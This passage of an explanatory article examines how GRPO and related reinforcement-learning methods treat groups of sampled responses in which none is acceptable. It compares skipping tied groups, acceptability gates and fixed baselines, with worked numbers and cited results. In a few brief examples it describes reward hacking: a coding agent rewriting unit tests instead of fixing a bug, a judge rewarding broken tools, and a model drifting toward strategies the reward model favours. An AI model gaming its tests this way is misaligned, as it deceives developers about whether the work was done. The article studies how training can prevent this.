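# Should training pause reward optimization when no sampled behavior is acceptable?

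## How scored samples become an update, and what a pause would stop

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. AI developers use it to improve models at mathematics and programming, and to shape how they behave as assistants and agents. If responses can be checked exactly, the scores come from a *verifier*, a program that might compare the response with a known answer or run unit tests on code. Another model can act as the *judge* for responses that can't be checked this way, such as essays or advice.

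The procedure works by comparing responses with one another, which works well when some are good and some are bad. But on a hard problem every response may be wrong, and on a task with an easy shortcut every response may take it. The scores may then be identical, or differ slightly and rank one bad response above the rest. One option is to pause reward optimization whenever every response is bad. The effect of pausing depends on what the algorithm would otherwise do with those responses.

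### From scores to an update

A *rollout* is one complete response or agent run. The rollouts sampled for the same prompt form a *group*. A common group size is eight, but *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm that most of this literature builds on, used 64.

That algorithm belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). For each rollout, the algorithm works out which small change to the weights would most increase the probability of exactly that rollout. In symbols this direction is ∇ log π(y_i | x), where π is the policy, x the prompt and y_i rollout number i. The algorithm multiplies each direction by a number, the *advantage* A_i, and averages over the G rollouts in the group:

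update = (1/G) × Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x)

The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. An advantage near zero has little effect, as Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *ExTra*.

The advantage is the reward minus a *baseline*, which represents the model's usual performance on the prompt. Without a baseline, if three rollouts scored 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the algorithm would push all three up, and only the differences in how hard it pushed them would reflect which were better. With a baseline of 0.8, it pushes the best one up and the worst one down. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, restate the standard result that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

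Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, trains a second network to predict the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* replaced the network with the average reward of the group. The result is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It also divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

r_i is the reward of rollout i, and μ is the mean reward of its group. The standard deviation σ measures how spread out the rewards are, and equals the square root of the average squared distance from μ over the G rollouts. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in rollout i gets the same A_i.

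Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two rollouts out of eight are right. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the whole update equals σ times the difference between the average direction of the right rollouts and the average direction of the wrong ones. σ is largest when half the rollouts are right, and it is zero when all of them are right or all are wrong.

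### What the formula discards

Suppose we have two groups of four rollouts, with each response scored from 0 to 1. In group A, every response scores close to 0. In group B, one response scores 0, one scores 1, and two score 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.11 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mean (μ) | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Distance from mean | −0.01, +0.01, 0, 0 | −0.5, +0.5, 0, 0 |
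| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.0071 | 0.354 |
| Advantages | −1.41, +1.41, 0, 0 | −1.41, +1.41, 0, 0 |

The two groups have the same advantages, so GRPO gives the 0.12 response in group A the same weight as the perfect response in group B. Nothing in the bottom row shows that every response in group A is bad. Implementation details shift these figures slightly. Code often adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, and a constant of 0.0001 lowers the group A figures to ±1.39. Computing σ with G − 1 instead of G in the denominator gives ±1.22 in both groups.

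*MO-GRPO* (2025) gives the general algebra. Multiplying every reward in a group by a positive number a and then adding a number b changes the mean from μ to aμ + b and the standard deviation from σ to aσ. Subtracting the mean cancels b, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels a, so the advantage is unchanged. Group B is group A with a = 50 and b = −5.

Subtracting the mean removes the level of the rewards, and dividing by σ removes their scale. A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") omits the division, so its advantages would be ±0.01 in group A and ±0.5 in group B. Training would still push toward the 0.12 response, but fifty times less strongly than toward the higher-scoring response in group B. Dr. GRPO keeps the scale of the rewards, but it still subtracts the mean, so their level is still lost.

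*ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that work with high-resolution images, points out that the division also makes the average squared advantage exactly 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal. Tiny reward differences therefore produce advantages as large overall as big differences do. Suppose twelve rollouts score alike, except that one receives a small penalty, for instance for an additional zoom. However small the penalty, that rollout gets an advantage of −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1. Similarly, if eleven failures score alike and a twelfth scores slightly higher, the twelfth gets +3.32, more than three times what a right answer gets in an evenly split group.

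### Tied, near-tied and wholly failed groups

The phrase "no acceptable sample" covers three situations that GRPO treats quite differently. In the table, the judge's typical error is 0.05 and the developer would accept nothing scoring below 0.7.

| Situation | Example rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Near-tied | 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.11 | −1.41, +1.41, 0, 0 |
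| Wholly failed, rewards differ | 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.15 | −1.07, +1.60, −0.53, 0 |

In a *tied group*, all rollouts receive the same reward. Papers often call the prompt for such a group a *zero-variance prompt*. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the advantage formula is undefined in this case, because it divides zero by zero, and that standard implementations set every advantage to zero. So plain GRPO already pauses reward-based updates on a tied group.

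Ties are very common. If p is the model's success rate on a prompt, meaning the chance that one fresh rollout is acceptable, a group of G rollouts scored pass or fail ties with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 5% and a group size of eight, about two groups in three are all wrong. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would tie. *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted ties in the logs of a training run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, also with groups of eight. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced tied groups, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. Both figures include groups in which every answer was right, so they overstate how often every answer in a group is wrong. The rise in the MATH run may partly reflect problems that the model had learned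 to solve every time.

A *near-tied group* is one whose rewards differ by no more than the scorer's typical error. GRPO still updates on such a group, and it scales the differences up to the usual size whether they reflect quality or only the scorer's error. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a case from training a recommender, where the reward for a suggestion was the share of 40 responders who had named the item. If one list in a group hits an item that a single responder named, that hit gets the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 named. The paper presents this as a worst case, not a typical outcome. Near-ties also occur among excellent responses, where reinforcing the wrong one does less damage.

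In a *wholly failed group*, no rollout is acceptable. Four zeros from a verifier fit this definition, but the troublesome case is the last row of the table, where the scores differ by well more than the judge's error. The response that scored 0.30 is better than the others but still unacceptable. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages within a group always sum to zero, so whenever the rewards differ, GRPO pushes up the probability of at least one rollout, however bad the group. If four runs of a coding agent all rewrite the unit tests instead of fixing the bug, and a judge scores the tidiest rewrite slightly higher, GRPO makes tidy test-rewriting more likely.

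The ranking could not have prevented this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". Someone has to judge separately whether the best of those peers is good enough. A pass-or-fail verifier builds that judgment into the reward by giving 1 to an acceptable response and 0 to any other. Only a passing response can then have a positive advantage, and a group of failures always ties. If the verifier is right, GRPO never reinforces a least bad option under such rewards. The problem arises with graded rewards, which include judges' scores, partial credit and sums of several terms. There the cutoff of 0.7 is in the developer's mind or a policy document, and the advantage formula doesn't include it.

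*ANCORA* (2026) describes a self-play system for formally verifiable tasks that uses pure pass-or-fail rewards, partly for this reason. The paper reports that partial credit for well-formed but wrong outputs harmed training. It considers a zero update on a failed group strictly better than graded penalties, which it says would push the model in "arbitrary directions". That claim is too strong in general, because grades that track real progress toward a solution do not point in arbitrary directions. Whether a zero update is better depends largely on the quality of the grading.

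### What a pause switches off, and what keeps running

"Pause" can mean dropping one rollout, one group or a whole training step. A *gate* is a rule that drops any of these when a condition is met.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested excluding individual rollouts from the reward update. Early in training, responses were limited to about 8,000 tokens, and around 40% ran past the limit. A truncated response contains no final answer, so the verifier scores it 0 even if it was on the way to a correct one. The Skywork team tried masking the advantages of these rollouts. They found that penalising truncated rollouts did no harm in later stages and made responses shorter, and they left the mask out of the final recipe.

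Dropping a rollout can also change the advantages of the others, depending on when the gate acts. In group B, the rewards are 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the gate drops the complete failure after the advantages are computed, the other three responses keep theirs, which are +1.41, 0 and 0. If it drops the failure beforehand, the mean reward rises to 0.67 and the advantages become +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so GRPO penalizes the two halfway responses it would otherwise have left alone.

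Gating whole groups avoids that complication. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes masking tied groups out of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Tied groups have zero advantages, but they still dilute the loss because it is averaged over the batch, the set of groups used in one step. If half the groups are tied, leaving them out of the count doubles the weight of each remaining group. DAPO, another GRPO variant, also discards tied groups and draws more samples to refill the batch.

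Even a group with zero advantages can move the model, because reward is often not the only term in the loss. *DeepSeekMath* adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two models assign more different probabilities to the same text. In the paper's derivation, the weight on each token is

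A_i + β (π_ref / π − 1)

where π_ref and π are the probabilities that the reference model and the current model give to that token, and β sets the strength of the penalty (0.04 in that work). With A_i at zero, only the second part remains. It is negative for any token that the current model favors more than the reference does, so it pulls the model back. A gate that blocks only the reward therefore turns the pause into a slight return toward the starting point.

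*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It selected 190 MATH problems for which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, got the same verdict on all 512 sampled rollouts. On this set, called Zero-Variance MATH, the advantage signal vanished and the drift penalty dominated the update. The paper concludes that such problems mainly keep the model near the reference and do not make it more capable.

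The formula predicts this finding, which is limited as evidence about failure. The 190 problems include both cases that the model always solved and cases that it never solved. Failing all 512 attempts doesn't prove that a problem is out of reach, since this could still happen with a success rate of about half a percent. The experiments also used a drift penalty, with β at 0.001, while many current runs use none. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, for version 0.22.1 of a widely used training library, gives a default β of zero and describes leaving the term out as common practice. In such runs, no drift penalty acts on a tied group.

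An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many possible next tokens, can keep running in the same way. Developers add it to stop the model from settling too early on one way of answering. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* warns that zero-advantage groups contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the loss but may still contribute to the drift and entropy terms. Those terms then gain relative weight, which can make training less stable. Skywork therefore removed these groups from the batch, which stops all the terms for those prompts.

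Finally, the optimizer converts the computed direction into a change of weights. AdamW, a common choice, keeps a running average of past directions (momentum) and continues to move along it after the current direction has dropped to zero. *ANCORA* calculates that, at usual settings, each further step is about 0.9 times as large as the last, and the leftover motion adds up to roughly nine or ten ordinary steps. AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, whatever the rewards. Plain stochastic gradient descent keeps no such average, as *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) explains, so a zero direction produces no momentum drift. In PyTorch, an optimizer still takes its step when it receives a gradient of zero but skips it when it receives no gradient at all, so AdamW stops completely only in the second case.

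This drift matters only when every group in a batch ties, leaving the batch with no signal. If 44% of groups tie, that will practically never happen in a batch of 128 prompts, and the remaining groups supply a new update direction. *ANCORA* considers a much harsher case, in which one rollout in 256 succeeds and about 97% of groups of eight produce no signal. A batch of 32 such prompts would have no signal more than a third of the time. A gate on single groups never freezes the model's behavior on the prompts it removes, because updates from the other prompts keep changing the shared weights.

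When no sample in a group is acceptable, developers have three main options. They can skip the update, penalise every failure against a fixed standard, or supply an acceptable example that the model did not produce on its own.

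## The case for skipping the update

Skipping the update is the most cautious of these options. Its supporters argue that the algorithm should not update the model on a group whose scores give no trustworthy reason to prefer one response over another. Eight wrong answers that all score 0 provide no preference, and the differences among eight bad essays that a judge scores between 0.10 and 0.12 may be an accident of the scoring. Skipping the group loses one chance to learn, whereas training on a false preference teaches the model something wrong, and GRPO gives a false preference as much weight as a true one.

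Skipping the update can also free space for a more useful prompt. A training step has room for a limited number of groups, and a group that provides no learning signal takes a place that another prompt could use. The replacement might be a prompt the model solves half the time, where right and wrong answers are easy to contrast. The failed prompt can be tried again later, when the model may be able to solve it.

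Some developers have put these arguments into practice by dropping groups whose rewards are identical, and some also drop groups whose rewards barely differ. Others give no credit to unacceptable responses, so the rewards are identical when every response in a group fails.

### Dropping ties and refilling the batch

The best-known tie filter is *dynamic sampling*, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. One training step runs as follows:

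1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample 16 responses to each.
2. Compare each final answer with the known answer, and give +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. Discard every group in which all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong.
4. Put the other groups in a buffer. If the buffer is not yet full, go back to step 1 with new prompts.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

Since GRPO already gives a tied group zero advantages, discarding it removes no reward signal. Training changes because step 4 refills the batch, so each update averages over a full batch of informative groups. Yu and colleagues were mainly worried about groups in which every answer was correct. As their model improved, more prompts produced such groups, so fewer groups carried a signal and the updates became noisier.

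The DAPO paper trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Plain GRPO reached 30%. The paper then added five changes one after another, and the last, dynamic sampling, raised the score from 42% to 50%. That was the largest single gain, although dynamic sampling might have added more or less without the other four changes. It also filters out both all-right and all-wrong groups, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from skipping failures. The ablation behind Reinforce-Rej, another filtering method, separates the effects of removing each kind of group.

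Another of the five changes applies the same reasoning to single responses. Yu and colleagues first left truncated responses out of the loss, which raised the score from 30% to 36%. This supports skipping scores that developers have a specific reason to distrust, although the Skywork team dropped a similar mask from its final recipe.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tested dynamic sampling with groups of eight responses and found that it used more compute without improving accuracy. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. That cannot happen under DAPO's published rule, which keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the explanation looks doubtful. The lack of improvement still counts against the filter.

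### What the refilling costs

If a share z of groups tie, filling a batch with N untied groups takes N / (1 − z) prompts on average. DAPO uses batches of 512 prompts, so when half the groups tie, filling one takes 1,024 prompts with 16 responses each, or 16,384 responses. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the tied share can reach about 80% late in the training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. At that rate, dynamic sampling needs about five times as many rollouts as plain GRPO.

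Yu and colleagues report that the extra sampling did not significantly affect total training time. In a synchronized system, each step waits for the longest responses anyway, and the filtered run needed fewer steps. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, found much more overhead. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with each of several methods, including their own, DEPO, which tries to avoid sampling prompts whose responses will tie.

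| Method | Rollout time per step | GPU-hours | Average score, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 104 seconds | 528 | 37.9 |
| DAPO | 192 seconds | 905 | 39.8 |
| DEPO | 103 seconds | 530 | 39.4 |

DAPO beat GRPO by 1.9 points but used 71% more computing time. GRPO could have run for about 1,700 steps in that time, and the experiment doesn't show what it would have scored. The 1.9-point gain also includes the effect of DAPO's other changes. When Zhao and colleagues kept those changes but replaced dynamic sampling with their own filter, the model scored 40.3 using 530 GPU-hours. So in this experiment, DAPO's other changes did at least as well without the compute-intensive refilling.

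Tie filters have nonetheless become common in training software. Skywork's recipe includes one, and NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* documents dynamic sampling as an option in the company's training library. NVIDIA's version limits the number of rounds spent refilling a batch, to ten in the example configuration. If the batch is still not full, the program stops with an error, and the guide suggests changing the number of prompts or responses, or reconsidering how hard the data is. This is the most literal pause in any of these systems, because training does not resume until someone intervenes.

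DAPO's rule counts correct answers, while NVIDIA's rule checks whether the standard deviation of the rewards is above zero. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one also gets a penalty for excessive length, DAPO's rule drops the group. NVIDIA's rule keeps it if the penalty enters the reward before the check, and GRPO then gives the seven shorter wrong answers an advantage of +0.38 each.

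### Predicting ties before paying for them

Dynamic sampling finds out that a group is tied only after generating and scoring all of its responses. Zheng and colleagues try to predict ties from a prompt's history. They found that over 90% of the prompts that tied in a given epoch (one pass through the training prompts) had also tied in an earlier one. Their method, GRESO, skips a prompt before sampling with probability

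1 − p^z

where z is the number of times in a row that the prompt has most recently tied, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how often the method gives such prompts another try. If p were 0.5, GRESO would skip a prompt with three ties in a row 87.5% of the time. Compared with dynamic sampling, GRESO made the rollout stage up to 2.4 times faster and total training up to 2.0 times faster, with no loss of accuracy.

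GRESO skips at random because a tie can be temporary. In the same experiments, about 20% of previously tied prompts later produced useful groups again. Permanently removing a prompt after its first tie would have lost them. This matters especially for failed prompts, which a better model may start to solve.

Zhao and colleagues predict the main model's success rate on each question with a second model instead of the prompt's own history. This estimator is a small network that takes the question's text as input. For the first 100 steps, it learns from the results of ordinary GRPO training and isn't yet used to select prompts. After that, DEPO samples responses only for prompts with a predicted success rate between 20% and 80%, and the estimator keeps learning from the new results.

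This saves a lot of sampling, but DEPO also skips many groups that would not have tied. If the model solves a prompt 10% of the time, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers 57% of the time, yet DEPO would leave that prompt out. Zhao and colleagues accept this because their predictions are noisy and they want to prioritize prompts of moderate difficulty. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO beat GRPO by only 0.3 points on a dataset where most prompts were already of moderate difficulty, but by 0.8 points on an easier dataset and 1.5 on a harder one. This fits the resource argument, since a filter helps more when more of the batch would otherwise be wasted.

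A third approach works for agents, whose runs take many steps and can be stopped partway. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with eight runs per task and up to 30 steps per run. After step 10, they compared the action sequences of the eight runs. For each pair, they counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divided by the length of the longer sequence. If the average over all pairs was below 0.12, they stopped all eight runs and dropped the group from the update. They reasoned that eight runs doing nearly the same thing would probably all succeed or all fail.

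The first test of the rule used 100 completed groups, of which 25 had failed entirely, 14 had succeeded entirely and 61 were mixed. The rule would have stopped 21 groups: 10 complete failures, seven complete successes and four mixed groups. It would therefore have caught fewer than half of the failed groups and lost four useful ones. In all four, the runs began with the same drawer-by-drawer search but ended differently.

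Zhai and Wang then ran full training with four random seeds. The version with early stopping finished 10.7% sooner, and its success rate on the 50 test tasks was 2.5 percentage points higher. The time saving is well established, but the higher success rate amounts to little more than one additional task. Their explanation for the gain is at least consistent with their measurements. The share of zero-advantage groups in the update fell from about 40% to about 28%, which should make the average update about 1.2 times as large, and they measured 1.16 times.

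### Dropping groups with too little spread

Tie filters don't remove near-tied groups, such as the four bad responses that scored 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.11. They could be extended to drop any group whose score spread is below some threshold.

*StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026), which trains models to reason about images, excludes a group if its standard deviation is below 0.0001, on the grounds that it has "no meaningful relative signal". But the threshold is so low that it works almost exactly like a tie filter. The four bad responses above have a standard deviation of 0.0071, about 70 times the threshold.

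The rewards in *StructReward* show how a failed group can still trigger an update under such a rule. A response earns 0.10 for following the required format and 0.25 for a correct final answer. If the final answer is correct, it can earn up to about 0.86 more for intermediate results that match a reference solution. A wrong answer in the right format therefore earns only 0.10. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and one also breaks the format. The standard deviation of the rewards is then 0.033, far above the threshold, and GRPO reinforces the seven well-formatted wrong answers. Training doesn't pause, though the update may be useful early on, when the model is still learning the format.

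To catch near-ties, the threshold would have to be comparable to the scorer's typical error, which means a few hundredths for a judge that is usually off by 0.05. But a threshold that large would sometimes drop a group with a small but real difference in quality.

*UniWorld-V2* (UniWorld Team, 2025) uses a broader filter to train image-editing models. A model that can read both images and text scores each edit based on the original image, the instruction and the edited image, and the team rescales the score to between 0 and 1. Like GRPO, the training method subtracts the group's average score and divides by a measure of spread. The team's example is the instruction "change the car to red". Most attempts succeed, and the judge may score all of them above 0.95. The remaining differences are weak evidence of which edit is better, and dividing by a small standard deviation exaggerates them.

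The UniWorld Team discards a group of edits if its average score is above one threshold and its variance is below another, so the filter only skips groups in which all the edits are good. If every edit were bad and the scores were nearly equal, the group would stay in training. The results are therefore not direct evidence about pausing when every response is bad. The headline results also don't isolate the filter's effect. One base model improved from 3.71 to 4.02 on an image-editing benchmark, but the whole training method contributed to that gain.

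The same argument applies at the bottom of the scale, where reinforcing the wrong response also does more damage, so skipping is more attractive for bad groups. But a model has much more to learn from a prompt it fails than from one it already handles well, so skipping a bad group may also lose more learning.

### Withholding credit from unacceptable responses

A rule based on the spread of scores cannot stop GRPO from reinforcing the best of several bad responses when their scores clearly differ. Preventing this requires information about which responses are acceptable. An *acceptability gate* supplies it by setting the reward to zero for any response that fails a basic requirement. If every response fails, all the rewards tie at zero.

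The table shows whether GRPO would still update on four example groups under each rule. The gate uses a cutoff of 0.7.

| Rewards | Drop exact ties | Drop if spread is below 0.0001 | Drop if mean is high and spread is low | Zero any reward below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | No | No | No | No |
| 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
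| 0.96, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the gate stops the update in both the second and third rows. It allows the update in the last row because all four responses are acceptable, so a developer who worries about noise among good responses would also need a spread rule.

Gates are most useful when a reward combines a verifier with a judge. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write small software tools. Each tool has a Python function and a schema, a structured description that another model uses to call the function. If the schema named a function that wasn't in the code, the tool could not work, and the verifier gave it 0. The judge, a larger language model that graded code quality, only halved its score for the same fault.

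Tam and colleagues use the term "gradient leak" for cases where a judge's score rewards a tool that the verifier rejects. In their example, the judge's score counts for half, so a broken tool that gets 0.4 from the judge and 0 from the verifier still earns 0.2. Suppose four broken tools earn 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so GRPO makes the most polished broken tool more likely. The proposed fix is to set the judge's score to 0 whenever the verifier gives 0. All four tools then earn 0, so their advantages are also 0.

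The 0.2 is a worked example, not a reward from an actual run. Tam and colleagues did see training go wrong. The share of tools that failed the structural check rose from 2.6% at step 5 to 23.9% at step 6 and 28.6% at step 7. But their software ended failed attempts before the judge scored them, so the judge could not have rewarded those tools directly. They think it encouraged the failures indirectly, because it gave higher scores to code with many helper functions, the model wrote more of that code, and the function named in the schema went missing among the helpers. A gate alone would not have prevented this, because it doesn't change how the judge ranks the tools that pass. Tam and colleagues also rewrote the judge's instructions to state the requirement.

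Developers can use a gate and still benefit from a judge. In an ablation of the final system, removing the judge lowered accuracy on unseen tasks from 78.3% to 67.8%. Because the judge was useful for ranking tools, it makes sense to keep it but restrict which tools it may reward.

Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) tested a gate more directly in *From Outcomes to Strategies*. Their model writes a short strategy for a mathematics problem and then carries it out. A separate reward model estimates, from the problem and strategy alone, how likely the strategy is to lead to a correct answer. The gate multiplies this score by 1 if the final answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong, so even a good strategy earns no extra credit when the answer is wrong.

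A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.24% on four mathematics benchmarks with the gate and 59.25% without it. The ungated model peaked in accuracy in the second epoch and got worse in the third, while the gated model avoided this decline. The researchers suggest that the ungated model had drifted toward strategies that the reward model scored highly but that didn't produce correct answers, a form of reward hacking.

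This is the best evidence for a gate among these studies, but it is modest. The difference is one percentage point, and the reported variation comes from sampling ten answers per test problem, not from repeating the training. The ungated model still beat the model trained without a strategy score, which averaged 58.37%. Removing a different safeguard, which rescales the strategy scores within each group, lowered the average by about the same amount and also hurt accuracy in the third epoch, so the late decline is not unique to removing the gate. The gate also changes rewards in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and the experiment doesn't show how much of its benefit came from groups with no right answers.

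In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (August 2026), Zhang, Goel and Ahmad scored each step of a response on seven qualities, including logical validity and factual support. A step's reward was normally the weighted average of all seven scores, but if either logical validity or factual support scored below 0.5, the reward was the lower of those two scores. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward did no better than one trained with plain GRPO.

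However, the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit. It used one random seed and only two responses per group. With two responses, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal, so changing a reward matters only if it changes which response scores higher or creates a tie. In a later test with groups of four, the gated reward scored 19% and plain GRPO scored 18%, a difference of one question out of 100. Unlike the gate Tam and colleagues recommend, this one lowered the score of a bad step without setting it to zero, and it did not depend on whether the final answer was right. A group of wrong answers could therefore still earn different rewards instead of tying.

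The same problem affects the more successful gates. Zhang, An and colleagues gate the strategy score but not the reward for correct formatting. Tam and colleagues give a reward of −0.5 to code with a syntax error, even in the corrected version of the judge. In both systems, a group of failures can have unequal rewards, and GRPO will then reinforce some of them. A developer has to gate every term in the reward to guarantee that all failures get the same reward.

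The gate also needs a test of acceptability that is more reliable than the scores it overrides. Mathematics and programming often have one. For essays or advice, the developer may have to apply a cutoff to the judge's own score. A judge with a typical error of 0.05 will then misclassify some responses near the cutoff, and if only one bad response passes, GRPO will give it a large positive advantage.

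### Whether filtering distorts training

Critics object that a filter changes which prompts the model learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's filter favors prompts of medium difficulty. With eight samples per prompt, a prompt that the model solves half the time passes the filter in 99% of cases. A prompt with a 5% success rate passes in 34% of cases, and one with a 1% rate in 8%. Hard prompts, where the model has the most to learn, therefore enter the update much less often.

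This is true, but plain GRPO has the same problem, because a tied group contributes nothing to the reward-driven update even if it stays in the batch. Let g be the update from one randomly chosen group, and let z again be the share of groups that tie. The average update is then

E[g] = (1 − z) × E[g | not tied]

Dropping ties and refilling the batch gives E[g | not tied], which is the plain GRPO update divided by 1 − z, where z is the probability that a group is tied. The average update gets larger but points in the same direction, so dynamic sampling does not favor middling prompts any more than GRPO already does. This holds if every group counts equally and the loss has no drift penalty or entropy bonus. *Reinforce-Ada* addresses the bias toward middling prompts by varying the number of responses per prompt, so that hard prompts have a better chance of producing a useful group.

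The objection is stronger against filters that drop groups with nonzero advantages, because dropping them can change the direction of the average update as well as its size. DEPO drops such a group when it excludes a prompt with a 10% success rate, GRESO when it skips a prompt that would have become useful again, and a spread threshold when it removes a near-tied group.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, propose a correction. Their method, Dynamic Pruning Policy Optimization, drops prompts at random and gives more weight to similar prompts that remain. After the first epoch, it ranks prompts by the average size of their advantages when the model last trained on them. Each prompt in the lower half then has a fixed probability of being skipped. If P is a prompt's probability of being skipped and C is the share of all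 prompts that remain, the weight of a remaining prompt is

C / (1 − P)

Suppose there are 100 prompts and the method skips each of the lower 50 with probability 0.5. On average, it keeps 25 of those and all of the upper 50, so C is 0.75. Each remaining prompt from the lower half gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, and each prompt from the upper half gets 0.75. The total weight of each half is then 37.5 (25 × 1.5 for the lower and 50 × 0.75 for the upper), so the two halves count equally, as they did before skipping. The method also drops individual responses with small advantages and applies the same kind of correction to the rest.

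Zhu and colleagues report that this made training 2.37 times faster for a 4-billion-parameter model and raised average accuracy by 3.36% over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. The speedup is expected, because fewer responses are generated. The accuracy gain is harder to explain, because the correction is designed to keep the average update the same.

The correction works only if every prompt has some chance of being kept. If a rule always drops a certain kind of group, no similar group remains to receive the extra weight, and the formula divides by zero because P is 1. DAPO's tie filter always drops ties, but it needs no correction because ties contribute nothing. A strict spread threshold also drops near-tied groups that do contribute, so it needs the correction, which is possible only if the developer keeps some of those groups at random.

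Even then, a developer who distrusts near-tied groups may not want the correction. If a filter keeps one such group in ten and gives it ten times the relative weight, those groups will on average influence the model as much as before. That makes sense if the purpose of skipping is to save computing time, but not if it is to keep unreliable preferences out of training.

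## The case for penalising failures against a fixed standard

When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, even though the verifier has marked every answer wrong. Supporters of a fixed standard want to train on those verdicts. They blame the baseline, which works like grading on a curve. A response counts as good if it beats the group's average, even when the whole group has failed. Skipping failed groups avoids some of the damage but keeps the relative baseline. With a fixed pass mark as the baseline, no failure can count as good, and training can continue.

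Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Prompt Left Behind* that GRPO penalizes a wrong answer only if another answer in the group is right. In a group of eight with one right answer, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong, each gets zero, even though the model did worse.

Skipping also wastes computation. In one set of experiments, generating responses took about half the time of a training step, and for between 30% and 99% of the prompts in a batch, every response received the same reward. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) counted only the groups in which every response was wrong. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 16 responses per problem, these made up nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end.

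### A floor under the baseline

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, keep the group mean as the baseline but stop it from falling below a fixed floor:

b = max(floor, μ)

A_i = r_i − b

The floor is the lowest reward that counts as acceptable. If the group's mean reward μ is below the floor, the baseline is the floor itself. Every failure then has a negative advantage, and worse failures have more negative ones. If μ is above the floor, the baseline is the group mean, as in GRPO, and an acceptable response has a positive advantage only if its reward is above the mean. A failure still has a negative advantage, because its reward is below the floor and therefore below the mean.

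With a floor of 0.7, the four example groups from the previous section come out as follows:

| Rewards | Group mean | Baseline | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.70, −0.70, −0.70, −0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.7 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.59, −0.59 |
| 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.7 | −0.65, −0.40, −0.60, −0.55 |
| 0.96, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0, +0.01, −0.01, 0 |

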